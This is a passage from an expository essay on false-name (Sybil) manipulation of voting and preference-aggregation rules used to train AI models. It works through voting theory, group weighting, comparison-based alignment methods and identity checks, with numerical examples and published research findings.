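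The price also has to rise in proportion to the amount bought. *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (Goel and Plaut, 2020) studies markets in which large purchases cost more per unit, as they do with some water companies. Under its prices, buyers reach the division that maximises a generalised average with an exponent r between 0 and 1. For one good, the price of x units grows as x to the power 1/r. At r = 1/2, two units cost four times as much as one, so a buyer who splits the purchase between two identities halves her bill. At r = 1/4, closer to the Nash product, the same split cuts her bill to an eighth. She saves nothing only at r = 1, where the market maximises the sum. Goel and Plaut prove that in some markets no pricing rule leads to the intended division if buyers can invent identities.

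## Rules that ignore duplicates, and what they give up

A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several identities, whatever anyone reports. Strategyproofness is a weaker requirement because it only rules out gains from false reports by a fixed list of participants. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that majority rule with two behaviours is strategyproof but not false-name-proof, because a second vote can turn a tie into a win.

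### From auctions to votes

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara introduced the property in 2004 for auctions that sell several items at once. Suppose an auctioneer sells two items under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, where winners pay for the loss they cause the others and a bidder with one name has no reason to lie. One bidder offers 10 for the pair, and a second bidder values the pair at 8. If the second bidder bids honestly, she loses. If she instead bids under two names, each offering 10 for one item, both names win. She gets both items for free, because the winning bids of the other participants total 10 whether or not each name takes part.

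Auction designers have found some reasonable false-name-proof rules, according to Wagman and Conitzer, but voting allows far fewer. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) works out exactly what is possible for rules that turn rankings into a lottery over the options and treat all voters alike. It requires these rules to be false-name-proof and neutral, meaning that they treat all options alike. It also requires participation, meaning that nobody ever gains by not voting.

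Every rule that meets these conditions picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and picks the one that all voters prefer, if there is one. If not, it tosses a fair coin to choose between the two.

With two options, a vote of 100 to 1 therefore ends in a coin toss. If nine users want A and one wants B, B gets half, five times its share under the Nash product. The rules also do badly when people agree. With ten options, a unanimous favourite is among the two drawn only a fifth of the time, so the rules pick it at most that often. In the earlier example where everybody likes a compromise C almost as much as their favourite, they show C only a third of the time.

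With one supporter each for A and B, a rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must give each behaviour half. Adding a second, identical account for B can't raise B's share, or the first supporter would have a reason to create it. It can't lower B's share either, or a real second supporter would stay away. The same is true of every further account on either side, so A and B each get half however many people support them.

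### Copies and anonymity

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, apply similar reasoning to rules that pick a single option without a lottery. They require only that no voter gain by repeating her own vote, and call protection against any extra votes the strong version of this condition. If a rule also satisfies participation, an exact copy of a vote can't change the outcome, because voters rank all options without ties and a change could make the vote's owner neither better nor worse off.

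They deduce that the rule must be anonymous, meaning that the outcome doesn't depend on who cast which vote. Suppose a newcomer with the same ranking replaces a voter. This is equivalent to the newcomer joining as a copy and the original voter then leaving, and neither step changes the outcome.

A rule without protection against duplicates can satisfy participation and still treat one person differently from everyone else. One such rule adopts a particular person's preference whenever she takes part and otherwise keeps the status quo. On a social network such as X, an impostor could open an account in her name and control the decision.

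Anonymity then conflicts with neutrality. If two options have one supporter each, swapping the options' names on both ballots gives the rule the same two ballots from different people. An anonymous rule must choose the same option as before, but a neutral rule must choose the other. Bonifacio and Fioravanti conclude that no rule over unrestricted rankings combines protection against copies, participation and neutrality. A lottery avoids the contradiction by giving each option a probability of one half.

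A developer can give up neutrality, for example by showing A unless every account prefers B. This rule is false-name-proof in the strong sense, but it lets any single account veto B.

More rules are possible if people's preferences have a known structure. Suppose users choose which of an assistant's settings to turn on, and nobody's opinion about one setting depends on the other settings. The developer can then turn on a setting if at least one account wants it, or only if all accounts do. Another of Bonifacio and Fioravanti's rules counts each distinct combination of settings once, however many accounts request it, and turns on the settings that appear in more than half of these combinations.

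That last rule ignores exact copies, but a user can still manipulate it by opening accounts with different preferences. Suppose 999 users want both warnings and slang off, and one user wants only warnings. Warnings appear in one of the two distinct combinations, so they stay off. If she opens a second account and uses it to request both warnings and slang, warnings appear in two of three combinations, and the rule turns them on for everybody. The worst-off rule also ignores exact copies and can be manipulated in a similar way. In the earlier example where one agent likes a and b, a second only b and a third only c, the first can raise her utility from 1/2 to 2/3 by adding an account that likes only a.

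### Two electorates that look the same

The Nash product gives like-minded groups influence in proportion to their size, and no rule can do this reliably if it sees only reports. Consider two electorates:

| | People who want A | People who want B | Reports for A | Reports for B | B's share by head-count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has one account | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| The B supporter has nine accounts | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.1 |

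The software receives the same eighteen reports in both cases, so it must choose the same mix. The Nash product gives B half, which is right for the first electorate but five times too much for the second. A rule that gave B a tenth would leave nine honest people in the first electorate with far less than their share. Giving B 0.3 keeps the larger error as small as possible, but is still wrong by 0.2 in both cases. With 81 reports for B, its share by head-count would be 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other, and every rule would be wrong by at least 0.4 in one of them.

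This argument doesn't use the formula for the Nash product, so it also applies to any other formula that is equally proportional. In *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) use the same method to study inequality measures on platforms where one person can secretly hold several accounts. A person who owns everything can appear as two accounts with half each, or as two accounts with 90% and 10%. A measure that ignores such splits must rate both cases the same, and they prove that such a measure can depend only on total wealth.

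A large number of accounts does not by itself prevent manipulation. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) studies a market rule that is strategy-proof in the large when each account belongs to a different person. Under some regularity assumptions, Nag proves that the rule keeps this property when people hold several accounts only if every person's share of the accounts shrinks towards zero.

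A developer therefore needs information that the reports don't contain, such as what an account costs, whom its owner knows or how many accounts are fake.

### When extra votes cost something

Wagman and Conitzer assume that the first vote is free and that each additional one costs its owner at least c, in units where getting her preferred option is worth 1. The cost could be the effort of registering another email address. For two options, they find the false-name-proof rule that responds most strongly to votes while satisfying neutrality and participation. A unanimous choice always wins. Otherwise the leading option wins with probability

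1/2 + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1.

An extra vote raises the chance that its owner's choice wins by at most c, so its benefit never exceeds its cost. With c = 0.05 and nine votes to one, A wins with probability 0.9, which coincidentally equals its Nash share. But the rule depends on the size of the lead, not the ratio, so with 90 votes to 10, A always wins. Wagman and Conitzer prove that as the population grows, the probability that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1. They welcome this because they want to imitate majority rule, but it leaves the minority's choice with almost no chance of winning in a large population.

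The rule also depends on people acting alone. Suppose c is 0.15 and the vote stands at two to two. If each of A's supporters adds a vote, A's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so each gains 0.3 and loses only 0.15 by adding the vote. To prevent this, the rule has to respond much more weakly to the votes. If c is 0.05, the best version that resists such coalitions gives A a probability of only 0.64 at nine votes to one and 0.61 at 90 to 10.

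### Using links between accounts

The developer can also use a map of who knows whom to distinguish electorates that send the same reports. A person can freely link her own fake accounts to each other, but a link to a stranger requires the stranger's consent. If eight of the dissenter's nine accounts are connected to everyone else only through the ninth, the developer can count all nine as one.

Using links between users to screen out fakes works only if real people rarely accept links from fakes. It also excludes some real users, since a newcomer whose only contact is the friend who invited her looks just like a fake. Paid annotators who work alone may have no links to examine. In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) note that many researchers use such networks to look for fakes, but argue that nobody can count on finding them all.

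### Favouring the status quo

Shahaf and colleagues instead design voting rules for electorates in which some fake accounts remain. The rules treat the status quo differently from proposals to change it, an approach the researchers take from *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017). When a share σ of the accounts is fake, a proposal passes only if more than 1/2 + σ/2 of all accounts support it.

With 100 accounts, ten of them fake, a proposal needs more than 55 votes. Even if all the fakes support it, more than 45 of the 90 real people must support it too. Fakes therefore can never force through a change that most real people don't want, a property Shahaf and colleagues call safety. But the fakes can block changes. If all ten oppose the proposal, it needs support from more than 61% of the real people, and with 20% fakes it would need more than 75%. If a third of the accounts are fake, they can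 block a proposal that every real person supports, so the rule loses what Shahaf and colleagues call liveness.

Another pair of indistinguishable electorates shows that no other rule can avoid the one-third limit. Suppose three of nine accounts are fake and a proposal gets six votes to three. If the three opponents are the fakes, all six real people want the change, and a live rule must allow it. If all three fakes are supporters, the real people are split three to three, and a safe rule must keep the status quo. The votes are the same in both cases, so no rule can be both live and safe.

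Shahaf and colleagues say that Conitzer's negative result doesn't apply to their model because their model has a special fallback option. Their guarantee is also weaker than his. In the electorate of 100, if 50 of the 90 real people want a change, the ten fakes decide whether it gets 60 votes or 50, so their owner still gains by having them. The rule also requires an estimate of σ, which Shahaf and colleagues suggest getting by inspecting a random sample of accounts.

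Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, get the same effect by adding virtual votes for the status quo, and allow for real people who don't vote. If these non-voters are a share μ of all real people and fakes, a rule can be both safe and live only if 3σ + 2μ < 1. With 10% fakes, fewer than 35% may abstain. Turnout can be much lower than this requires. In a vote on part of the city budget in Cambridge, Massachusetts, only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. If those who vote are a random sample of the real people, the fakes need only be fewer than a third of the accounts that vote.

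Virtual votes also work when people choose a position on a dial and the rule takes the median. Suppose eight users want 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, with a median of 0.5. Two fake votes at 1 would raise it to 0.55. If the dial is currently at 0.3, adding two virtual votes there brings the median back to 0.5. If the fake votes are at 0 instead, the median with the virtual votes is 0.4, so the fake votes can only slow the move away from the current position.

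### A status-quo share in a Nash product

Meir, Talmon and colleagues (2022) say in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Low Voter Turnout* that their mechanism can be combined with any voting rule. They don't discuss the Nash product, so we can only infer how well the mechanism would work with it, but it seems to offer much weaker protection there.

Suppose an assistant always shows A, and the developer adds virtual participants who want only A. In a majority vote, one virtual participant cancels one fake account. Under the Nash product, if nine users want A and one wants B, the developer needs nine virtual participants to cancel one fake account for B, because B's share stays at a tenth only if A's side remains nine times as large. The developer would have to know the true size of the minority to choose the right number.

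No number of virtual participants can reduce B's share to zero when only fake accounts want B, because the Nash product gives every account some of what it wants. With 90 real users for A and ten fakes for B, adding ten virtual participants for A reduces B's share only from 10% to 9.1%. The virtual participants also hold back changes that real users want, since the assistant would still show A in about 9% of cases if all 100 accounts were real and wanted B.

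The developer could instead average the new Nash mix with the current one. Suppose B's share is 0.1 and the dissenter opens eight more accounts, which would raise it to 0.5. If each mix counts for half, B's share rises to 0.3 in the first round of training, 0.4 in the second and 0.45 in the third. This gives the developer time to find the fakes, but it delays honest changes just as much.

A third rule treats the new Nash mix as a proposal and adopts it only if more than 1/2 + σ/2 of the accounts prefer it to the current mix. This keeps the safety guarantee if real people vote honestly on the proposal, but it brings back majority rule. If the assistant currently always shows A, nine of the ten users would lose by moving to the Nash mix and would vote it down, so the one who wants B would never get her tenth of the mix.

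## Weighting groups instead of accounts

A developer who can't tell how many people control a set of accounts may still know how large certain groups are. A census, for example, gives the share of residents in each region, and fake accounts don't change it. If the developer weights each region by its share, extra accounts from a region can't give that region more influence.

The resulting rule is a group-level Nash product. Each group has a utility U, computed from its members' reports, and a weight w, which the developer fixes from an outside source. With m groups, weights that add up to 1 and disagreement points of zero, the rule picks the mix that maximises

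U₁^(w₁) × U₂^(w₂) × … × Uₘ^(wₘ).

The developer also has to decide how to compute a group's utility. It could be the average of the members' utilities or their geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of n utilities), which amounts to a Nash product inside the group. With the geometric mean, each of the n accounts' utilities in a group with weight w is raised to the power w/n in the overall product, so a new account takes its weight from the other accounts in the group.

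### One attacker among a hundred people

Suppose 60 people want only behaviour X, 39 want only y₁ and one wants only y₂. If each person has one account and all accounts count equally, the Nash product gives the three behaviours 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The supporter of y₂ then opens 60 more accounts.

Suppose the developer knows that the 60 supporters of X live in one region and the other 40 people in another, and gives the regions weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The table shows the effect of the 60 copies under each rule.

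| | X | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, accounts counted equally | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 |
| 60 copies, accounts counted equally | 0.375 | 0.244 | 0.381 |
| 60 copies, group weights, Nash product inside groups | 0.600 | 0.156 | 0.244 |
| 60 copies, group weights, average inside groups | 0.600 | 0 | 0.400 |

The second region has 100 accounts, of which 61 want y₂. If the Nash product is used within each group, y₂ gets 61% of the region's 0.4, or 0.244. More duplicate accounts wanting y₂ would bring its share closer to 0.4 but never above it.

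With averages, the second region's utility is 0.39 times y₁'s share plus 0.61 times y₂'s share. This is highest when y₂ gets the whole 0.4, which is more than the 0.381 the attacker gets without group weights. She needs only 39 copies, because y₂ gets the whole 0.4 once it has 40 accounts to y₁'s 39. If the developer doesn't normalise reports, she can multiply her utilities by 40 instead of making copies, since scale invariance doesn't apply to individuals whose utilities the rule averages.

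In this example, group weights fully protect the supporters of X but leave the supporters of y₁ worse off than they would be without the weights. The attack lowers the y₁ supporters' utility from 0.39 to 0.244 when accounts count equally, and to 0.156 with group weights and a Nash product inside the groups. The weights cap the attacker's gain, but all of it comes from the supporters of y₁.

The root in the geometric mean is needed to keep a group's size from affecting its influence. If the developer raised the plain product of the members' utilities to the group's weight instead, the 60 copies would reduce X's share from 0.69 to 0.47.

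### How much the other groups keep

A region may also lose support it had in other regions. Suppose 20 of the 40 people in the second region want X, 19 want y₁ and one wants y₂. With honest reports, X gets a share of 0.8, of which 0.2 comes from the second region. After the attack, those 20 people hold only a fifth of their region's accounts, so X falls to 0.68.

A group with weight w gets at least a share w of the highest utility that any mix could give it, so a group with weight 0.6 gets at least 60% of that utility. This follows from a group version of the inequality that limited a single liar. If p is the mix that the rule chooses and v is any other mix, the ratios U(v)/U(p), each multiplied by its group's weight, add up to at most 1, so no single term can exceed 1. The guarantee holds whatever the accounts in other groups report, as long as utilities are concave and never negative.

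The guarantee applies to the utility the rule computes from a group's reports, so it is useful only if those reports are mostly genuine.

### Choosing which group to join

An attacker who can choose her group will look for one with a high weight and few members. Suppose 1,000 annotators take part, but a group with a weight of 0.1 supplies only five of them. Each of the five has a weight of 0.02, about 22 times that of an annotator outside the group. If the attacker adds five fake accounts to this group, all asking for a behaviour that nobody else wants, that behaviour gets half of the group's weight, or 0.05. If accounts counted equally, she would need 53 fakes for the same result. Correcting for low turnout with fixed weights can thus greatly reduce the number of fake accounts an attacker needs.

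An attacker who can claim to belong to any group can defeat this defence. In the 60/39/1 example, suppose she registers 36 of her 60 extra accounts in the first region and 24 in the second. The first region then has 96 accounts, of which 36 want y₂, and the second has 64, of which 25 do. The share of y₂ is 0.6 × 36/96 + 0.4 × 25/64, or 0.381, the same as when the developer counts accounts equally. The supporters of X again have a share of 0.375.

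Smaller groups reduce this problem only if an attacker can't enter many of them. If 10,000 people form ten equal groups, 1,000 fakes who join one group get half its weight, or 5% of the mix. If the same people form 1,000 equal groups, ten fakes can get half the weight of one group, but that is only 0.05% of the mix. However, 1,000 fakes spread over 100 of these groups, ten in each, get 5% again.

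If people can found new groups and all groups have the same weight, an attacker who adds a third group to an existing two gets a third of the total weight with one account. Software that forms groups from people's votes has a similar weakness. The experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project multiplied two groups' rates of agreement, so enough fake accounts voting alike could have become one of the groups and blocked any principle the attacker disliked.

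### Harsanyi's paradox and the incentive to split

Giving every group the same weight, whatever its size, can hurt people who join together. Suppose three people divide one unit of money and get nothing unless all agree. The Nash product gives each of them 1/3. If two of them bargain as a single party, each party gets 1/2, so each member of the pair gets only 1/4. This is called the joint-bargaining paradox. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) traces it to a 1977 book by John Harsanyi.

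Chae and Heidhues (2001), in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, propose a solution that treats a coalition as an institution with preferences of its own. When nothing happens without everyone's agreement, people never gain by forming a coalition under this solution, though they can in other situations. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, give the formula. The solution maximises the product of everyone's gains, each raised to the power 1/c, where c is the size of that person's group. This is the group-level Nash product with equal weights for all groups and a Nash product inside each. They also prove that five other solutions for players in coalitions reduce to the same formula in bargaining problems.

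The paradox also applies to shared behaviours. If two users want A and one wants B, maximising the Nash product means showing A two thirds of the time. If the developer treats the two users who want A as one group and gives that group the same weight as the user who wants B, A's share falls to a half.

Weighting groups hurts the honest pair, but it also protects outsiders from copies. Chae and Heidhues derive their solution partly from the condition that a group of identical members can send a single representative without changing what any member gets. A group with one member and 60 copies of her therefore has no more power than the member alone. But the solution rewards splitting, because a person who registers every account as a separate group gets a group's full weight for each one.

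*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) characterises a wider family of solutions. In the published version, each solution gives a group bargaining power proportional to its size raised to a constant power α ≥ 0. Groups have equal power when α = 0 and power proportional to their size when α = 1. The table shows what happens to the pair who merge and how much power an attacker gets from four accounts, counting the power of a one-member group as 1.

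| α | Share of each member of the merged pair | Power of four accounts in one group | Power of four accounts in four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 1 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 0.293 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 16 | 4 |

The attacker does best by splitting her accounts into separate groups when α < 1 and by merging them into one group when α > 1. She always gets a power of at least 4, so no choice of α makes duplicates useless if people can form groups freely.

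The same conflict appears in attempts to remove the paradox. Chae and Heidhues explain the paradox by saying that people who merge exchange several "rights to talk" for one. Vidal-Puga models this right as the chance to make a proposal. A randomly chosen member of each coalition makes a proposal, and once each coalition has approved its member's proposal, a draw decides which proposal goes to everyone else. In a three-person example, two players who act together each lose about 1% if every coalition has the same chance in the draw, but each gain almost 3% if a coalition's chance is proportional to its size.

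Under Vidal-Puga's formula, a coalition can gain power from a member who contributes nothing. Suppose two players are dividing one unit, and a third player, whose agreement nobody needs, joins player 2. Player 1's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Vidal-Puga defends giving such members bargaining power, but this would give fake accounts the same power.

*A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues), an earlier version of the coalition paper, points out that the paradox matters less when people can't leave their groups. Its example is countries negotiating cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, where each country is a coalition of local governments. The same applies to regions with census weights if people can't misstate where they live. The developer can then weight each group by population, so that large groups aren't penalized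 for being one party and additional accounts don't increase a group's weight.

### Inferring group sizes from comparisons

Most developers who train a model on comparisons don't know which groups their annotators belong to. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates group sizes from the comparisons. It defines a group as everyone who shares a favourite answer, and aims to show each answer with a probability close to its group's share of the population. It calls this population-proportional alignment.

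Pooled comparisons don't reveal these shares. Suppose a third of people rank three answers 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 1, 3, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. In a second population, two thirds rank them 1, 2, 3 and one third rank them 3, 2, 1. In both populations, answer 1 beats answer 2, and both beat answer 3, in two thirds of comparisons. But answer 2 is the favourite of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second.

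Pairwise comparisons put an upper limit on the size of the group whose favourite is a given answer. Everyone in the group prefers that answer to every rival, so the group's share of people can't exceed the answer's lowest winning rate. Kim and colleagues' method computes this limit for each answer and divides it by the sum of all the limits to get the answer's probability. In the example, the limits are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

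This method isn't a Nash product, because it ignores how strongly people feel and doesn't multiply their utilities. The difference is large in the earlier example, where half the people want A, half want B and everybody likes the compromise C almost as much as their favourite. All three answers have a limit of 1/2, so the method shows each a third of the time, while the Nash product always shows C.

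Kim and colleagues also limit what a group can gain by misreporting its rankings. A group does best to keep ranking its true favourite first, so its own limit, u, stays the same. It can only lower the limits of the other answers, and these can't fall below the true shares of their groups. If the group's share is w, the other limits add up to at least 1 − w, so its favourite gets at most

u/(u + 1 − w),

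which is never more than (1 + w)/2. The simpler bound is weak for small groups, since it would allow a group with 1% of the population to get its favourite shown 50.5% of the time. The sharper one can be much stricter. In the 60/39/1 example, suppose the supporters of X rank y₁ second, and those of y₁ and y₂ rank each other's favourite second. The limits are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.01, so y₂ gets slightly less than 0.01. Its supporter can't raise it above 0.01 by lying.

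The bound assumes that the group's share stays the same, so it doesn't cover duplicate accounts, which can increase that share. If she adds 60 accounts that each make as many comparisons as a real person, and all 61 claim to rank X second, the limits become 0.375, 0.244 and 0.381. These add up to 1, so y₂ gets 0.381, as it does under a Nash product that counts accounts equally. But the method pools comparisons, so she gains nothing by dividing a fixed number of them among several accounts.

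The experiments measured proportionality by the group that fared worst relative to its size. A level of 1 means that each group's favourite answer is chosen with a probability at least equal to the group's share of people, and 0 means that some group's favourite is never chosen. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, ordinary RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback both scored 0, and the new method scored 0.49. The new method's choices were less popular, beating a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning.

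The method has a setting that shifts it towards majority choices. At a moderate value, a group that misreported raised its favourite's probability by less than 0.001 on average, compared with 0.061 under RLHF and 0.012 under Nash learning from human feedback.

The results for language models were less clear. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on simulated preferences among ten colours. Their method reached a proportionality level of only 0.09, against 0.00 for direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. On more varied prompts, with simulated groups of 80% and 20%, it scored 0.50 against 0.38 when the groups preferred different styles, but only 0.14 against 0.13 when they differed in expertise. Part of the difficulty is unavoidable, since the paper proves that no method based on pooled comparisons can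 guarantee a level above 2/M for M answers in every population, which is 0.2 for ten answers.

### Guarantees for groups known in advance

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, assume that the developer knows the groups and can show them different answers. Their assistant has information about each user, such as saved settings and custom instructions. The developer lists the groups beforehand, and a user can belong to several, for example one based on age and another based on expertise.

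Overlap between groups makes the problem harder, because a person in two groups can receive only one mix of answers. Training a separate mix for every combination of groups would require up to 2^K mixes for K groups, many with hardly any data. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps one mix and one weight per group. When a user arrives, it combines the mixes of her groups according to their weights. She then compares two answers, and the algorithm uses her choice to update all of those groups. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds of training.

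The algorithm guarantees that within each group, no single fixed mix would win many more comparisons than it loses against the answers members actually get. The possible error shrinks with the square root of the number of sampled users in the group, so if one group is a quarter the size of another, reaching the same accuracy for it takes four times as many sampled users overall. Adding more groups increases the error only slightly.

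If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, this also guarantees each group a certain level of average utility. With enough data, and utilities between 0 and 1, the best fixed mix for a group can be better than what its members get by at most a factor of

(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1),

where β measures how consistently people choose the answer they like more. The factor is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.07 at β = 4. It grows because someone who almost always chooses her preferred answer reveals little about how strongly she prefers it. Brodkey and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee a better factor if it sees one comparison per user and the groups say nothing about people's preferences.

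One test of the algorithm used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups. For the worst-off group, the best fixed mix was better than the algorithm's answers by a factor of 1.08 on average. The factor was 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback, which chose one mix for everybody. Choosing a coffee at random would have been fairer to the worst-off group than that single mix, with a factor of 1.12. In a second test, a language model played people of different ages and backgrounds and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The factors were 1.07 for the algorithm and 1.36 for Nash learning.

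This method aims for a high average utility within each group and doesn't multiply the groups' utilities, so it isn't a Nash product either. A minority within a group therefore has no guaranteed share, and copies can take over the group's average, much as they did in the second region.

The guarantee also depends on group membership being correct, but users can claim to belong to any group in their custom instructions. Showing groups different answers gives some users a reason to be honest, since a beginner who claims to be an expert will get answers meant for experts. As with private goods, a false claim then hurts the person who makes it. But a company that uses fake accounts to influence the answers experts receive doesn't mind if those accounts get the same answers.

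### Who chooses the groups and weights

One objection to group weights is that whoever chooses them can decide the outcome. In the 60/39/1 example, a developer who grouped people by the behaviour they support and gave the three groups equal weight would raise y₂'s share from 0.01 to 1/3, although only one person wants it.

The boundaries can matter as much as the weights. Suppose 60 people want X and 40 want Y, and the developer divides them into two equally weighted regions of 50. On the first map, all 40 supporters of Y live in one region. On the second, each region has 20 of them. If the rule averages utilities inside regions, Y gets 1/3 on the first map and nothing on the second. If it uses a Nash product inside regions, Y gets 0.4 on both.

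This suggests a way to limit the developer's power. When each group's weight equals its share of the population and the rule uses a Nash product inside groups, equal turnout and no extra accounts mean that every participant has the same weight. The outcome is then the ordinary Nash mix, however the developer draws the group boundaries. The boundaries matter only when turnout differs between groups or fake accounts appear, and in those cases counting accounts isn't neutral either.

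Defenders of group weights can argue that a developer who counts accounts is also choosing weights. Under Kalai's replication result, a person with k accounts has weight k, and a group that makes up 40% of the population but 10% of the accounts has a weight of 10%. Nobody announced these weights, and the people who benefit from them often set them. Weights taken from a census are at least public, so people can dispute them before training starts.

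This reply shows that counting accounts also needs a justification, but not that any particular list of groups is right. A census counts a country's residents, who may differ greatly from an assistant's users. For many divisions that matter for an assistant's behaviour, such as expertise or religious observance, there is no reliable count or membership is easy to claim falsely. Group weights are easiest to defend for divisions such as region of residence, where official figures exist and the developer can check at least some of the claims. If anyone can join a group just by claiming membership, weighting it gives almost no protection against duplicate accounts, and the developer still has to make a controversial choice of weights.

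## Identity checks and the price of an extra account

Besides weighting groups, a developer can make accounts harder to get by requiring a phone number, a passport or other proof of identity before accepting anyone's reports. This works only if an extra account costs a cheat more than it brings in.

### What a second identity is worth

Suppose one user wants behaviour B, m others want only A, and full control of the assistant would be worth V dollars to her. With k accounts, she gets B in a share k/(m + k) of cases, so a second account raises her share from 1/(m + 1) to 2/(m + 2). The increase is worth

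V × m/((m + 1)(m + 2)),

or roughly V/m when m is large. With nine others and V at $1,000, the second account is worth $82. With 999 others, it is worth about $1, or about $1,000 if V is a million dollars.

Each extra account is worth less to a cheat than the one before, so a price that makes the second account unprofitable also makes the third and fourth unprofitable. The check must therefore cost a cheat more than about V/m. This threshold falls as the honest population grows. For someone with a million dollars at stake, a second account is worth $1,000 against 999 opponents and $10 against 99,999.

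However, m counts annotators, whereas V may grow with the number of users. Suppose an assistant has a million users, and steering its answers is worth $1 per user to some company. If only 1,000 people give feedback, a second account is worth about $1,000 to the company. That value would double if the number of users doubled and the number of annotators stayed the same.

Charging everyone for an account is a poor solution, because honest people pay too. A price of V/m, paid by m people, adds up to V. In the example with 999 others and a million dollars at stake, the honest participants would together pay about $997,000 to keep one cheat from opening a second account. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, cite a similar conclusion about email, where requiring enough computation to deter spammers would also burden legitimate senders. A good check lets each person open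 one account easily but makes a second hard to open.

### Why somebody has to keep the list

Making a second account more expensive than the first requires detecting that the same person holds both. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research argued that this is practically impossible in a large network without a trusted authority that matches identities to their owners. Otherwise, a computer can only test unfamiliar identities itself or rely on what others report about them.

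Two strangers can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time that one puzzle takes. But an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ten participants. The tests also have to run at the same time, or the attacker can reuse the same resources for each identity. Similarly, if a developer asks each annotator for an hour of work a day, someone with ten free hours a day can pose as ten annotators.

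Vouching doesn't prevent duplicate identities. If a newcomer needs three existing participants to vouch for her, any three cheats can vouch for as many invented newcomers as they like, and so can one cheat who has passed the direct test three times. If honest participants don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even a cheat with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of three, which gives him 300 identities if there are 900 honest participants.

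Douceur concludes that a system can keep out duplicates without an authority only if all participants have nearly equal resources, all identities are tested at once, and each identity needs more participants to vouch for it than there are cheats in the whole system. He considers these conditions unrealistic at scale.

Some organizations serve as identity authorities without knowing it. Systems that identify computers by their network addresses rely on whoever assigns the addresses, and a developer who checks phone numbers relies on phone companies, which never promised to give each person only one number. Douceur warns that an unrelated change to such a system can undermine the security of everything built on it.

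Even an authority can't easily make sure that each person gets only one identity. Levine, Shields and Margolin (2006) point out in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* that Douceur offers no method for doing so. They write that in practice it takes a manual or in-person process, and that the authority also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

### The available checks

| Check | What it verifies | How many one person can hold | Cost to honest users | Privacy and exclusion |
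|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Access to a number that receives a code | Many | A phone | Sites can use the number to track people |
| Payment card | A valid card | Several, including virtual cards | A card, sometimes a fee | Hits people with low incomes hardest |
| Government document | A document, often with a matching face | Few, if the checker compares records | Time, and giving up anonymity | Leaks expose legal identities; many people have no document |
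| Biometric proof of personhood | A body that the system hasn't enrolled before | One per system | A scan | The system handles data about people's bodies |
| Vouching | The word of existing participants | No limit if enough of them collude | Finding people to vouch | Reveals contacts; shuts out newcomers who know nobody |
| Personhood credential | That an issuer has accepted the holder as a person | One per issuer | Enrolling and renewing | Hides identity, but gives issuers power over access |

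Phone checks are the easiest to price. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek and colleagues, 2025) tracks what sellers charge for the text-message codes that confirm new accounts on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average code cost $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high Japanese price to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules.

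With 999 honest opponents and accounts at $0.26 each, a phone check deters only people with less than about $260 at stake. Someone with a million dollars at stake would keep buying accounts until another was worth less than 26 cents. She would then have about 61,000 accounts, bought for $16,000, and would win 98% of cases. At the Japanese price, she would stop at about 13,000 accounts and win 93%. A developer would surely notice so many new accounts, but the phone check itself wouldn't stop them.

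The codes don't always work. The Cambridge researchers verified fake American Facebook accounts in 21% of attempts with one large provider and over 90% with another. But annotators usually earn money, so a fake account can pay for itself. If a developer pays a dollar for a batch of comparisons, a 26-cent account earns back its price after one batch, and its owner can have software make the comparisons.

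Document checks cost a cheat more, but they reveal a person's identity when the developer only needs to know whether that person already has an account. They are also getting weaker. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a driving licence, and that cheats can buy photographs of real people holding their passports.

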